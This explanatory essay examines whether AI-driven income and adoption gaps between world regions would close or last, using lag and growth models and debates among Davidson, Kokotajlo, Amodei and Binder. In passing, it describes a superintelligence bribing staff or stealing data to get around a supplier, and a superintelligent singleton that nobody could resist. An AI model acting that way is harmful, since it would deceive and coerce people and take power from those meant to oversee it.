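# Whether AI-Driven Gaps Between World Regions Would Pass or Last

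## What it means for a gap between regions to pass or to last

Very capable artificial intelligence (AI) may transform some countries years before others. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about what would happen next. Some expect the rest of the world to catch up quickly, since software costs almost nothing to copy and a sufficiently capable AI could remove many of the obstacles that hold poor countries back. Others expect bad infrastructure, weak institutions, politics or deliberate exclusion to keep some regions behind for decades, perhaps permanently. They often mean different things by a "gap" between regions.

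An office worker in Mumbai can open ChatGPT on a phone about as easily as one in Chicago, but generative AI is less widely used in India than in the United States. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, against 17.6% of Indians, based on Microsoft's own usage data adjusted for devices, internet access and population. If AI keeps improving until it can run most of an economy, and American output begins to grow several times faster than it ever has, India might follow in five years, in fifty, or never. Even if India followed in five years, people would still have to decide whether that delay mattered.

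### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Both definitions cover only cognitive ability, but an economy also needs robots, factories and power stations, so many years may pass between the arrival of AGI and a visible change in what a given country produces.

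A region here is a country or a group of countries. A frontier economy, currently mainly the United States or China, adopts the most advanced technology first. A follower economy adopts technology that others used before it. Frontier status depends little on the share of citizens who use a chatbot. Microsoft estimates that share at 16.4% in China, lower than in India, though its data probably miss much Chinese use.

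Diffusion is the spread of a technology from where it is first used to other places, and the adoption lag is how many years after the frontier a follower adopts it. Convergence here means that poorer economies grow faster than richer ones, so that the income ratio between them falls. Diffusion does not guarantee convergence, because a country can receive every new technology and still fall further behind if it receives them late or makes little use of them.

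### Access, productive use, income and political order

Access to AI is the easiest thing to spread. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (2026), mentions a friend of its author in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. Whether Benin's economy benefits from such access depends on productive use, meaning how much paid or otherwise useful work firms, farms, hospitals and ministries do with the technology.

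In the United States, 43% of firms say they use AI in some way, but only about 23% of India's formal firms do, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026), and the gap is wider for advanced applications. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its warehouse around AI, so these percentages don't measure intensity of use, meaning how heavily a country uses a technology once it has arrived. The World Bank expects access to spread faster than meaningful adoption wherever reliable power, orderly data, digital skills and competent management are missing.

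The income gap can move in a different direction from both. The World Bank projects that South Asia will grow 6.8% a year in 2026–27, the fastest of any region, compared with the usual American rate of around 2%. The ratio of Indian to American incomes is therefore probably rising while the gap in AI use grows in percentage points.

Regions can also differ in political order, meaning who makes binding decisions and whether people there can refuse terms that outsiders set. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), Philip Schellekens, the chief economist for Asia and the Pacific at the United Nations Development Programme, treats governance as a channel separate from the economy. Schellekens warns that countries with weak regulators may come to rely on opaque foreign systems that they cannot audit. A government in that position could lose control over how its own welfare offices decide cases even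 as national income doubled, so the political gap would widen while the income gap narrowed.

### Three ways to measure a gap

Even for a single quantity, the size of a gap depends on the measure. Microsoft's estimates for the two countries show how quickly the measures diverge.

| Period | United States | India | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 14.2% | 12.1 | 1.85 |
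| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 15.7% | 12.6 | 1.80 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 17.6% | 13.7 | 1.78 |

The absolute difference grew and the ratio fell, so a journalist could use the same table to report that India was falling behind or that it was catching up. Microsoft stresses the widening divide between the richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South", which grew from 9.8 points to 12.1 over these periods. The ratio between the two groups barely moved, from 1.75 to 1.79. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the divide widened further in the second quarter of 2026, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Its figures of 28.8% and 16.2% put the groups 12.6 points apart, with a ratio of 1.78.

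The share of a population that uses AI also can't exceed 100%, so if use keeps rising everywhere, the gap between regions must eventually shrink. Income has no such limit, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting future incomes from trends in AI use.

The third measure is the number of years by which one place trails another. In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, Pavle Sicherl (1987) defined it as the time between the dates on which two groups reach the same level. In one of Sicherl's examples, men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's, and women were seven years behind because their wages had only reached the level of men's in 1969. The lag can also be estimated forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. India's share of AI users rose by 3.4 percentage points in roughly nine months, and at that pace it would reach today's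 American share in about three years.

For quantities that grow at a steady rate, Sicherl shows that the number of years one region is behind another equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between them divided by the growth rate. If growth speeds up equally in both regions, the lag in years therefore shrinks, while the ratio stays the same and the absolute difference widens faster. For example, if two economies have incomes of $80,000 and $8,000 per person and both grow at 2% a year, the poorer one is ln(10)/0.02, or about 115 years, behind. If both grow at 18% instead, the ratio is still ten and the poorer economy is less than 13 years behind, but after a decade the difference in income per person has grown from $72,000 to about $436,000.

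No single measure gives the true size of the gap, because different measures matter to different people. A patient waiting for a new treatment cares about how many years their region is behind. A government bidding against richer governments for computer chips cares about the ratio. A migrant cares about the dollar difference, which is close to what they stand to gain by moving.

### What a constant lag does to incomes

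In the simplest model, a follower region repeats the frontier's path exactly, L years later. If frontier income at time t is Y₀e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, then follower income is Y₀e^(g(t−L)), and the ratio of frontier to follower income is e^(gL).

| Lag | Growth of 2% | Growth of 5% | Growth of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.11 | 1.28 | 2.46 |
| 10 years | 1.22 | 1.65 | 6.05 |
| 20 years | 1.49 | 2.72 | 36.6 |

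At 2% growth, a follower that trails the leader by 20 years is about a third poorer. At 18%, the rate that Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes for a fully automated economy, the same lag means the leader's income is about 37 times the follower's. The follower responds as quickly and competently as before, but the leader's income now doubles a little over five times during the lag, compared with just over half a doubling at 2% growth.

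The ratio would rise to 37 gradually. If frontier growth switched from 2% to 18%, the follower would continue to grow at 2% for another 20 years, and the ratio would climb by 16% a year until the follower's own growth accelerated. After that, the ratio would stay constant. The follower would be exactly 20 years behind throughout, so someone who tracked only the lag would see no change.

Much depends on whether the lag is constant, and there are old reasons to doubt that it is. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began with a model of this kind, in which the technology that managers use trails the best available by a fixed number of years, with a shorter lag for better-educated managers. The model implies that managers adopt a hugely profitable technique no sooner than a marginally profitable one, which Nelson and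 Phelps thought unreasonable.

In their second model, the pace of adoption rises with the distance still to cover. The ratio between best available and actual technology then settles at 1 + g/φ, where g is the growth rate of the frontier and φ is the speed of adoption. If φ is 0.05 and income moves in step with technology, the ratio is 1.4 at 2% growth, close to the result of a 20-year lag. At 18% growth it is 4.6, while a 20-year lag gives 37. Because the two models differ by a factor of eight in an explosion but give similar results in ordinary times, data from ordinary times will not easily settle which is right. In both models, faster growth at the frontier means a larger standing gap. In the second, the gap disappears only if the frontier stops advancing.

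### Gaps that close, gaps that nothing closes, gaps that someone keeps open

Some gaps close by themselves because firms copy what works elsewhere and investors look for places where capital is scarce. Gaps also close after a burst of growth ends if the follower stays a constant L years behind the frontier, because it keeps growing fast for L years after the frontier slows. But closing can take a long time. Sicherl's formula for the time to full equality is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, divided by the difference in their growth rates. Starting from a ratio of 37, a follower that outgrows the leader by three percentage points every year needs about 120 years.

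Other gaps last because nothing narrows them. If both economies grow at 18% and the lag between them stays constant, the ratio of 37 persists indefinitely, even if nobody tries to preserve it. Latham-Proença notes that his model includes nothing that would close the gap it produces.

A third possibility is that someone keeps the gap open. A government may ban chip sales to a rival, or a company may refuse customers from certain countries. A follower's own rulers may keep a technology out because they fear what their citizens would do with it. The enforcer has to give something up to maintain the gap and needs the will and strength to continue, so a change of policy can end it. But if the enforcer grows so strong that nobody can make it stop, the gap can become lock-in, a state of affairs that some power or mechanism keeps in place indefinitely.

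In the early years, all three kinds of gap can produce identical statistics. A ratio that has risen for a decade may be about to fall, may have reached its permanent level, or may follow a path that depends on a decision in Washington or Beijing. Telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the gap, which also determines what would help. Waiting is a sensible response to the first kind but won't help with the second.

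### How short is temporary?

Coefficient Giving argues that even a gap that closes means billions of person-years lived at lower incomes, in reply to some people who expect fast catch-up and dismiss the interval before it as a blip. That seems right, but "lower" needs a baseline. A region that receives the benefits of AI ten years late may still be far richer than it would have been without AI. Its loss is relative to receiving them earlier, and how serious that loss is depends on whether people can make up for it afterwards.

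People in regions that fall behind can later make up much of what they lose. A family that gets a household robot in 2045 instead of 2040 has missed five years of convenience and will probably forget about them. A child who goes through ten years of bad schooling while children elsewhere have excellent AI tutors has lost more, though some of it is recoverable. For someone with a fatal disease that frontier hospitals can already cure, a two-year lag may last the rest of their life, and no later growth, however fast, can compensate them. So there is no single number of years below which a gap stops mattering, and for anything that kills people the threshold is close to zero.

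A temporary income gap between regions could cause a lasting political one. If the leading region used a brief advantage to settle borders, ownership or the rules of an international system, those arrangements might remain even if the income gap closed within a few years.

### Reach and sameness

Superintelligence is powerful enough that it would plausibly affect every place on Earth. But it could still leave regions in different conditions, so its global reach does not imply that regional differences would soon stop mattering.

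AI can affect people who never use it. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-center capacity, and the World Bank estimates that some 900 million people there are offline. AI could still change the price of their crops or the weapons of a neighboring country's army. Schellekens lists call centers among the workplaces most exposed to automation and names Viet Nam and the Philippines as economies that may face job displacement without the public money to cushion it. If a model running in Texas replaces a call-center worker in Manila, AI has affected both places, but the profits go to Texas.

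Even a single authority over the whole world would not by itself make regions alike. Empires have often governed their provinces on very different terms, and kept doing so for centuries.

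## Arguments that superintelligence would spread everywhere quickly

Five arguments support the view that superintelligence would reach every region within a few years of its arrival. If sound, they would establish different conclusions. For example, cheap copying would give people access to AI, while a robot industry that builds more of itself could make them rich. Proponents often make these arguments about AGI, and superintelligence would strengthen some of the premises and weaken others.

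### Software costs almost nothing to copy

The simplest argument starts from the fact that software is non-rival, meaning one party can use it without leaving less for others. A company that has trained a superintelligent model can run a second copy as easily as the first. It can also serve users over the internet, so a country doesn't need its own data centers. If the model is useful, people everywhere will want it. Access should therefore spread about as fast as people can sign up.

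Companies would also struggle to keep the knowledge behind such a model to themselves. Tom Davidson gives recent examples in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a published graph of performance against computing power made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals train their own models on its output.

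RAND, the American policy research institute, describes a more general version of this view, in which AGI is transformative but eventually spreads. Rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, so early leads erode, and the main uncertainty is how fast. This describes rivals that have money to invest, and many countries don't.

The argument from copying leaves out the chips that a model has to run on. A chip that is reviewing contracts for a bank in New York can't plan deliveries for a wholesaler in Malawi at the same time. When computing power is scarce, it goes to whoever gains most from it. Coefficient Giving's essay on catch-up growth uses a stylized example in which wages are $65,000 in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital. If AI replaces one worker in each city, the employer in Seattle can pay over 30 times as much for the same computing time.

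This problem would shrink if chip production caught up with demand. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) that a server costing about $425,000, including its share of the data center, could replace over a hundred workers. Even if those workers earned only $2,000 a year each, the server would recover its cost in about two years, not counting electricity. But bidding is currently concentrating computing power. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else.

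Cheap access would also not guarantee productive use. The economist Daniel Björkegren points out in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) that poorer countries have few jobs of the kind that AI now assists. Under 10% of their workers do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to existing jobs, starting with slides and emails, and a country with few such jobs has little opportunity to do the same.

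Imam and Temple (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, written for the International Monetary Fund. They argue that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access than on the capacity to use new knowledge. So the argument from copying is probably right about access, at least once chips are plentiful, but weak as an argument about income.

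### AI could supply the missing experts

AI could perhaps supply some of the expertise that poor regions lack. Coefficient Giving raises this objection to its own pessimism, using the example of a Nigerian firm that has trouble running a chemical plant because it can't find enough chemical engineers. If a lack of experts is what holds the plant back, and AI can do their work cheaply, then the plant can run. Many firms in poor regions have the same problem with other technologies, so AI would shorten the adoption lag for those technologies as well as for itself.

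Björkegren gives some reasons to think AI might spread quickly to poorer countries. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so a competent medical AI would meet a much greater need there. If AI could fully automate knowledge work, workers with little education could ask it for a whole marketing strategy, and a small manufacturer could order designs that used to take a team of industrial engineers. Countries with few professionals may also resist AI less. A proposed law in New York State would stop chatbots from giving advice that licensed professionals normally give, and a country with few such professionals has less reason to pass a similar law.

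Coefficient Giving considers this a reason for hope but doesn't think it outweighs the other obstacles, which include expensive machines, costly credit and unreliable power. How useful an expert is depends on what else is missing. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model automation, use the term "weak links" when the parts of a production process substitute poorly for one another, so that the worst-supplied part limits the whole.

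How much a plant gains from unlimited free engineering depends on its power supply. Suppose, as a toy example, that its output is 2/(1/E + 1/P), where E is its supply of engineering and P its supply of power. If E is 0.1 and P is 1, unlimited engineering raises output elevenfold, from 0.18 to 2. If both are 0.1, it only doubles output, from 0.1 to 0.2.

The argument therefore works well for a plant that lacks only engineers. Superintelligent advice would help with more problems than a human engineer's, since it might include a process that tolerates power cuts, but someone would still have to pay for the new equipment. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists could do much for smallholder farms, because other things limit farming. Björkegren also expects automated systems to need oversight from people with deep expertise, who may be plentiful enough only in places like Brazil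 and India. That concern applies to near-term AI and would presumably fade with superintelligence.

### What Amodei expects for poor countries

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a broader case of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that countries have escaped poverty and eradicated diseases by making good decisions, and that better intelligence should lead to better ones. But he is more cautious about poor countries than the essay's title suggests.

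Amodei is most hopeful about health. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Some health measures need only a few central decisions. A campaign wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment, and releasing altered mosquitoes could stop a disease without treating millions of patients.

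Amodei is hopeful but not confident about economic growth. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after officials made a few good policy choices, and AI advisers might help produce similar growth. The natural spread of new technology, like that of mobile phones through Africa without philanthropy, might add another 10 percentage points. Amodei calls the combined 20% annual growth a dream scenario and says it won't happen by default.

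Amodei says 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, however, that rate gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's level is around $13,000, so reaching it would take about ten years.

Amodei's doubts are mostly about people. Corruption and poverty make each other worse, and patients may distrust new treatments. Governments may not want AI advice on their economies, and Amodei doesn't think they should hand policy over to AI. Automation may also make it harder for countries that haven't yet industrialized to do so. The people least able to make good decisions might opt out of the technologies that would help them decide better, and fall further behind. Even if things go well, Amodei expects that those who are behind won't fully catch up in the first few years.

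By February 2026 Amodei sounded more worried. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that growth would come easily with powerful AI but distributing its benefits would not be easy, and that people in developing countries without functioning markets might get left behind. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that countries have usually caught up by combining foreign capital and know-how with underused labor, which can't work once labor is no longer scarce.

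Amodei clearly doesn't believe that the gains will spread by themselves. He suggested building data centers in Africa and starting AI-driven biotech companies in the developing world, with local people supervising the AI models. This may help during the transition, but Amodei accepted that humans might eventually have no role in such companies, and he didn't say what would then replace the old route out of poverty.

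### Most factories and workers are outside the leading country

Davidson's argument relies on the self-interest of AI companies instead of good policy. It runs roughly as follows, with the United States as the leader:

1. After AGI, American companies have abundant cognitive labor to sell.
2. That labor is worth far more in combination with manual workers, factories and raw materials.
3. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries.
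4. Several American companies compete to sell AI services.

These companies will therefore deploy their AI abroad, and most new machines will come from foreign factories. In Davidson's example, an American superintelligence tells workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines they already have. An AI company with a monopoly can charge enough to take most of the gains, but if several compete, the German firms may keep most of them. In either case, the robots are in Germany, and the robots they later build will be there too.

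The American government could forbid such sales, but a ban would cost American firms a lot of revenue and might lose them customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore expects the technology to spread widely unless the leader makes a large, coordinated effort to prevent it. Davidson offers this tentatively, as an objection to the essay's main argument that a leading country could outgrow everyone else. The essay leaves open whether American companies might gradually buy up foreign factories, or instruct their AIs not to help foreigners copy the technology.

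The choice of Germany matters because AI companies have the strongest reason to go where there are already good factories, skilled workers and reliable power. Mali has workers and some minerals, but manual labor loses its value once robots are cheap. So even if Davidson is right, the argument is mainly a reason to expect rapid spread to other industrial economies. It gives much less reason to expect rapid spread to the poorest regions, except those with raw materials that the new industries need.

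Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, thinks the argument fails even for Germany. In a public exchange with Davidson, he argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI let one country innovate 100 times faster, German engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete.

Leaks would also become rarer. Once AIs do the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, and a foreign government can't place a human spy among the researchers. Kokotajlo thinks the company could easily stop its AIs from leaking them. The company would keep its best systems in house and sell only the second-best, so its customers couldn't buy anything that would let them compete with it.

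Davidson replied that copying should be at least as easy to speed up as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues. Davidson also thought that selling products and publishing results spread more knowledge than spying does. The two turned out to have been imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that Germany would have good AI of its own or could rent it from American or Chinese companies, while Kokotajlo assumed that only one country would have superintelligence for some months, or perhaps years.

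If AI research accelerates as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, as Kokotajlo assumes, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. Davidson accepted that Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time, even with Chinese AI. But once software progress slowed, Germany would get roughly equal AI and could catch up if the physical build-out still had years to go.

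Davidson also thought that existing companies would have some bargaining power. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the second-place AI company. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could get around ASML by bribing its staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data, and that a leader would use its head start to slow its rivals.

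Kokotajlo seems right that a follower without comparable AI couldn't keep up by copying. The main question is how long the follower would lack such AI. Davidson's argument is strong if the second-best AI is only a few weeks behind and several companies sell theirs, but weak if one company has a long lead and can protect it. Both agreed that the leader would sell products abroad and build factories there. Kokotajlo doesn't find this very reassuring, because Europeans also built mines and railroads in Africa and India.

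### Industry that builds more of itself

Many of the obstacles discussed so far are shortages of power stations, factories and machines. If those could multiply quickly, a poor region might build in a decade what it has lacked for a century. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that they could. An AI able to do every remote job could also steer a robot, and robots and chips are made in factories. A fully automated economy could therefore manufacture its own workforce. It could reinvest most of its output, whereas the present economy consumes about four-fifths, partly because there is no point in building a factory that nobody can staff.

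Binder estimates that such an economy would double its physical output about once a year, using only 2017 production methods. The estimate relies on input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials used up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and K the equipment required. If the economy grows at rate g and nobody consumes or exports anything, then

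x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The highest g that any mix of industries can sustain is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. In an economy with a single industry, if each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, 50 cents remain for expansion. If a dollar of yearly output also requires a dollar of equipment, the economy can grow at 50% a year.

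*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* starts by assuming free labor, then adds one obstacle at a time. The figures below assume that factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining costs double, and energy costs more | 0.70 | 1.0 |
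| Buildings and equipment take time to become useful | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The need to build robots would barely slow growth. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Growth would be faster if producers adapted their methods to robots, and *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* puts the doubling time in that case at four to eight months. Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and not enough machine tools. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four.

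In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary model, by contrast, faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because some essential tasks still depend on human labor, which improves slowly. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. Much of the disagreement is about whether automation will be nearly complete. Binder assumes it will be, and if so, the estimate looks roughly right. The tables record real purchases, and even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would still be about two years or less.

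Poor regions might not share in this growth. Binder's calculation assumes a closed economy that has every industry it needs, from mining to machine tools. Malawi has few of these industries and would have to import its first machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models how an existing economy could start an automated sector by investing part of its output there each year. If it invests S a year and automated capital grows at rate g on its own, the automated capital after t years is (S/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

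The size of S doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, but it permanently affects the level of automated capital. A region that invests a tenth as much will always have a tenth as much automated capital, however fast both regions grow. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, it would be about four years behind. Foreign investors could give a poor region a larger start, but they would then own the factories. Binder thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, with construction moving to whichever places permit it.

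Binder treats slow diffusion as a minor matter, since a few years' delay is small next to our uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That's reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion will happen, but not for comparing regions, because if output doubles every year, a region that starts five years late produces 1/32 as much as the leader. Binder does think a wealthy American's standard of living could reach everyone within a decade or so of full automation. That would take more than ten times today's physical output, and Binder expects the main constraints to be political.

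### One authority over every region

The last argument is that the first actor to build superintelligence could impose its decisions everywhere, without relying on markets or goodwill. The argument assumes that this actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as technological and other advantages big enough to make complete world domination possible. If the actor used that advantage to stop everyone else from catching up, no region could stay outside the new order, whatever its infrastructure or institutions.

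In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, though not necessarily soon or through AI.

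A technological lead might not be decisive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a sufficiently large economic lead would bring enough new technology to remove those countries' ability to strike back. That may be true in the long run, but the argument depends on one country gaining control of the whole world quickly, which is less certain.

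Even if a singleton did form, gaps between regions could last. Its power to tax and to allocate territory would let it treat places differently. It could tax one continent to build hospitals on another, or take the second continent's minerals to enrich the first. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral and need not be monolithic. One might stay almost invisible and only guarantee security, which would leave existing income differences in place. A good one might preserve different kinds of society so that one mistake couldn't ruin them all.

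A singleton's treatment of different regions could depend on how it formed. Bostrom suggests that one created before anybody gained a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly. If a single state gained that lead first, it might take enormous resources for itself and then become the singleton.

A bad singleton could also remove the usual ways that gaps close. In a divided world, people can leave a badly governed state, technology from abroad eventually reaches it, and its rulers risk losing out to more successful rivals. A bad singleton would have no rivals, and its people would have nowhere else to go. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever, and it could keep a province poor for as long as it lasted.

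## Growth models in which poorer regions follow with a delay

A constant delay behind a fast-growing frontier is enough to open a large income gap. Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving to speed up growth in poorer countries and wrote its essay on catch-up growth, has built a model that explains where the delay comes from. The model starts from a single firm's decision about whether to replace a worker and produces an income gap of about five to one.

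### When a machine becomes cheaper than a person

In the model, an economy is a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. In country j, after t years, the machine's cost for task i is

ω_j × κ_i × e^(−λt)

Here κ measures how hard the task is to automate, and λ is the rate at which machine costs fall everywhere. The last term, ω, covers whatever makes machines more expensive or less effective in that country, such as costly credit, tariffs, unreliable power and a lack of engineers. A firm automates the task once the machine cost falls to what the firm pays a person for the same work.

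A few tasks are very easy to automate, a few are very hard, and most lie in between. So as machines get steadily cheaper, the share of tasks they do rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Latham-Proença assumes that this S-shaped rise takes 15 years at the frontier. Software and research might take only a few years, but power stations, factories and the reorganization of firms would take roughly another decade.

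Poorer economies follow the same curve later, partly because their wages are low. Coefficient Giving's Seattle and Lilongwe example also includes a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer in Seattle who replaces a $65,000 worker with the robot saves $15,000 a year. An employer in Lilongwe, where the worker earns $2,000, would lose $48,000.

If the robot's cost halves every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000, where the employer in Lilongwe breaks even. The employer in Seattle would have broken even at $65,000, about a year before those 14 years began. Lilongwe is therefore about 15 years behind Seattle, although both employers follow the same rule and can buy the same robot.

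### How the lag depends on the cost disadvantage

The general formula is

D = h × log₂(R)

where D is the lag in years, h is the time machine costs take to halve, and R is how many times less favorable the ratio of machine costs to labor costs is in the poorer economy. In the robot example R is 32.5, the ratio of the two wages. That is about five halvings, or 15 years.

Comparing wages alone exaggerates the disadvantage. Latham-Proença points out that an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but processes fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less. If three workers in Lilongwe do the work of one in Seattle, R falls to about 11 and the lag to about ten years. If the robot also costs twice as much to run in Lilongwe, the lag rises by three years.

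Each doubling of the disadvantage adds one halving time, so even a hundredfold disadvantage means a wait of about 20 years. The outlook for very poor countries in this model is therefore fairly good, as long as machine costs keep halving. If the robot could never cost less than $5,000 a year, an employer who pays $2,000 for the same work would have no reason to buy one until wages rose.

Latham-Proença's central case is a ten-year lag, which corresponds to a tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time. Estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of how earlier technologies spread suggest a similar lag. Latham-Proença also takes lags of 15 or 20 years seriously. Poor countries also produce different things from rich ones, which causes further delay that the formula leaves out. AI will probably automate cognitive work first, and Mali's economy depends more on farming and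 mining than on law or software.

### From a lag to an income gap

The model then converts automation into growth, which at the frontier starts at 2% a year and reaches 18% when machines do everything. The 18% comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year and people invest more than half of what the economy produces. Latham-Proença uses it as a benchmark, not a forecast. Growth accelerates most towards the end, because the last human tasks hold back everything else. When machines have taken over half of the tasks people do today, growth is only 7.7%.

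To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two versions of the same developing economy. Both would grow at 2.5% a year without AI. One receives the AI boost b(t), measured as extra growth per year, at the same time as the frontier, and the other receives it D years later. The gap between their incomes, y₀ and y_D, is then

ln(y₀/y_D) = ∫ b(s) ds, from t − D to t

The gap consists entirely of the boost from the last D years, which only the undelayed economy has had. Both economies have received the boost from before then, so it cancels out. In the central case the boost eventually settles at 16 percentage points, the difference between 18% and 2%. Ten years of that boost produce a gap of e^(0.16 × 10) = e^1.6, or a factor of about 4.95.

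The gap opens slowly. With Latham-Proença's starting income of $4,200 per person, the average for low- and middle-income countries outside China, the equations give these paths:

| Year | Income without delay | Income with a ten-year delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | $4,800 | 1.04 |
| 10 | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.40 |
| 15 | $16,900 | $6,400 | 2.66 |
| 20 | $42,700 | $9,700 | 4.40 |
| 25 | $108,000 | $21,800 | 4.95 |

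The delayed economy still does well by historical standards. Its income in year 25 is nearly three times the roughly $7,800 it would be without AI. But Latham-Proença values each year of faster adoption at the equivalent of 115 million lives saved, using Coefficient Giving's convention for converting income gains into welfare.

The delay multiplies the existing gap between a poor country and the frontier by 4.95. If the frontier starts out ten times richer, it ends up about 44 times richer after 25 years, even though the poorer economy's ordinary growth is half a percentage point faster. Saying that AI would make rich countries five times richer than poor ones would therefore badly understate the model's result.

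### Which assumptions the result depends on

The final ratio depends only on the size of the boost and the length of the lag. The length of the frontier's transition affects when the gap opens but not how wide it gets. The ratio grows exponentially with the product of the boost and the lag, so modest changes in either have large effects.

| Case | Boost (points) | Lag (years) | Eventual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
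| Central case | 16 | 10 | 4.95 |
| Shorter lag | 16 | 5 | 2.23 |
| Longer lag | 16 | 20 | 24.5 |
| Machines take over 75% of human tasks | 10.1 | 10 | 2.74 |
| Machines take over 50% of human tasks | 5.7 | 10 | 1.77 |
| Growth under full automation is 10% | 8 | 10 | 2.23 |
| Growth under full automation is 30% | 28 | 10 | 16.4 |

Automation could stop short of 100% because machines can't do some tasks, governments forbid it, or people want human teachers and carers. Latham-Proença has no estimate of where it would stop and assumes full automation because the exercise is about a strong takeoff. In a rapid-progress scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected growth of only about 5% in 2050. A three-percentage-point boost to growth with a ten-year lag would produce a ratio of 1.35, which a decade or two of good policy could plausibly reverse.

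The result depends especially on whether robots can automate physical work. Coefficient Giving's essay concedes that its main point matters much less if AI automates only cognitive work, because poor countries could then specialize in physical work for export. They have many young workers, who would still be worth hiring.

### Four ways the gap could develop afterwards

Latham-Proença's calculation stops in year 25, when both economies have received the full boost. The essay describes four possible continuations, which it calls the plateau, the fade, the singularity and the convergence.

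In the plateau, both economies keep growing at the same high rate and the ratio between them stays at about five. This only requires growth to stay high and nothing to help the follower grow faster than the leader. But growth of 18% can't last long on one planet, since after a century output would be more than 60 million times larger. A plateau could last for decades, long enough to matter to everyone alive at the time, but it probably couldn't be permanent.

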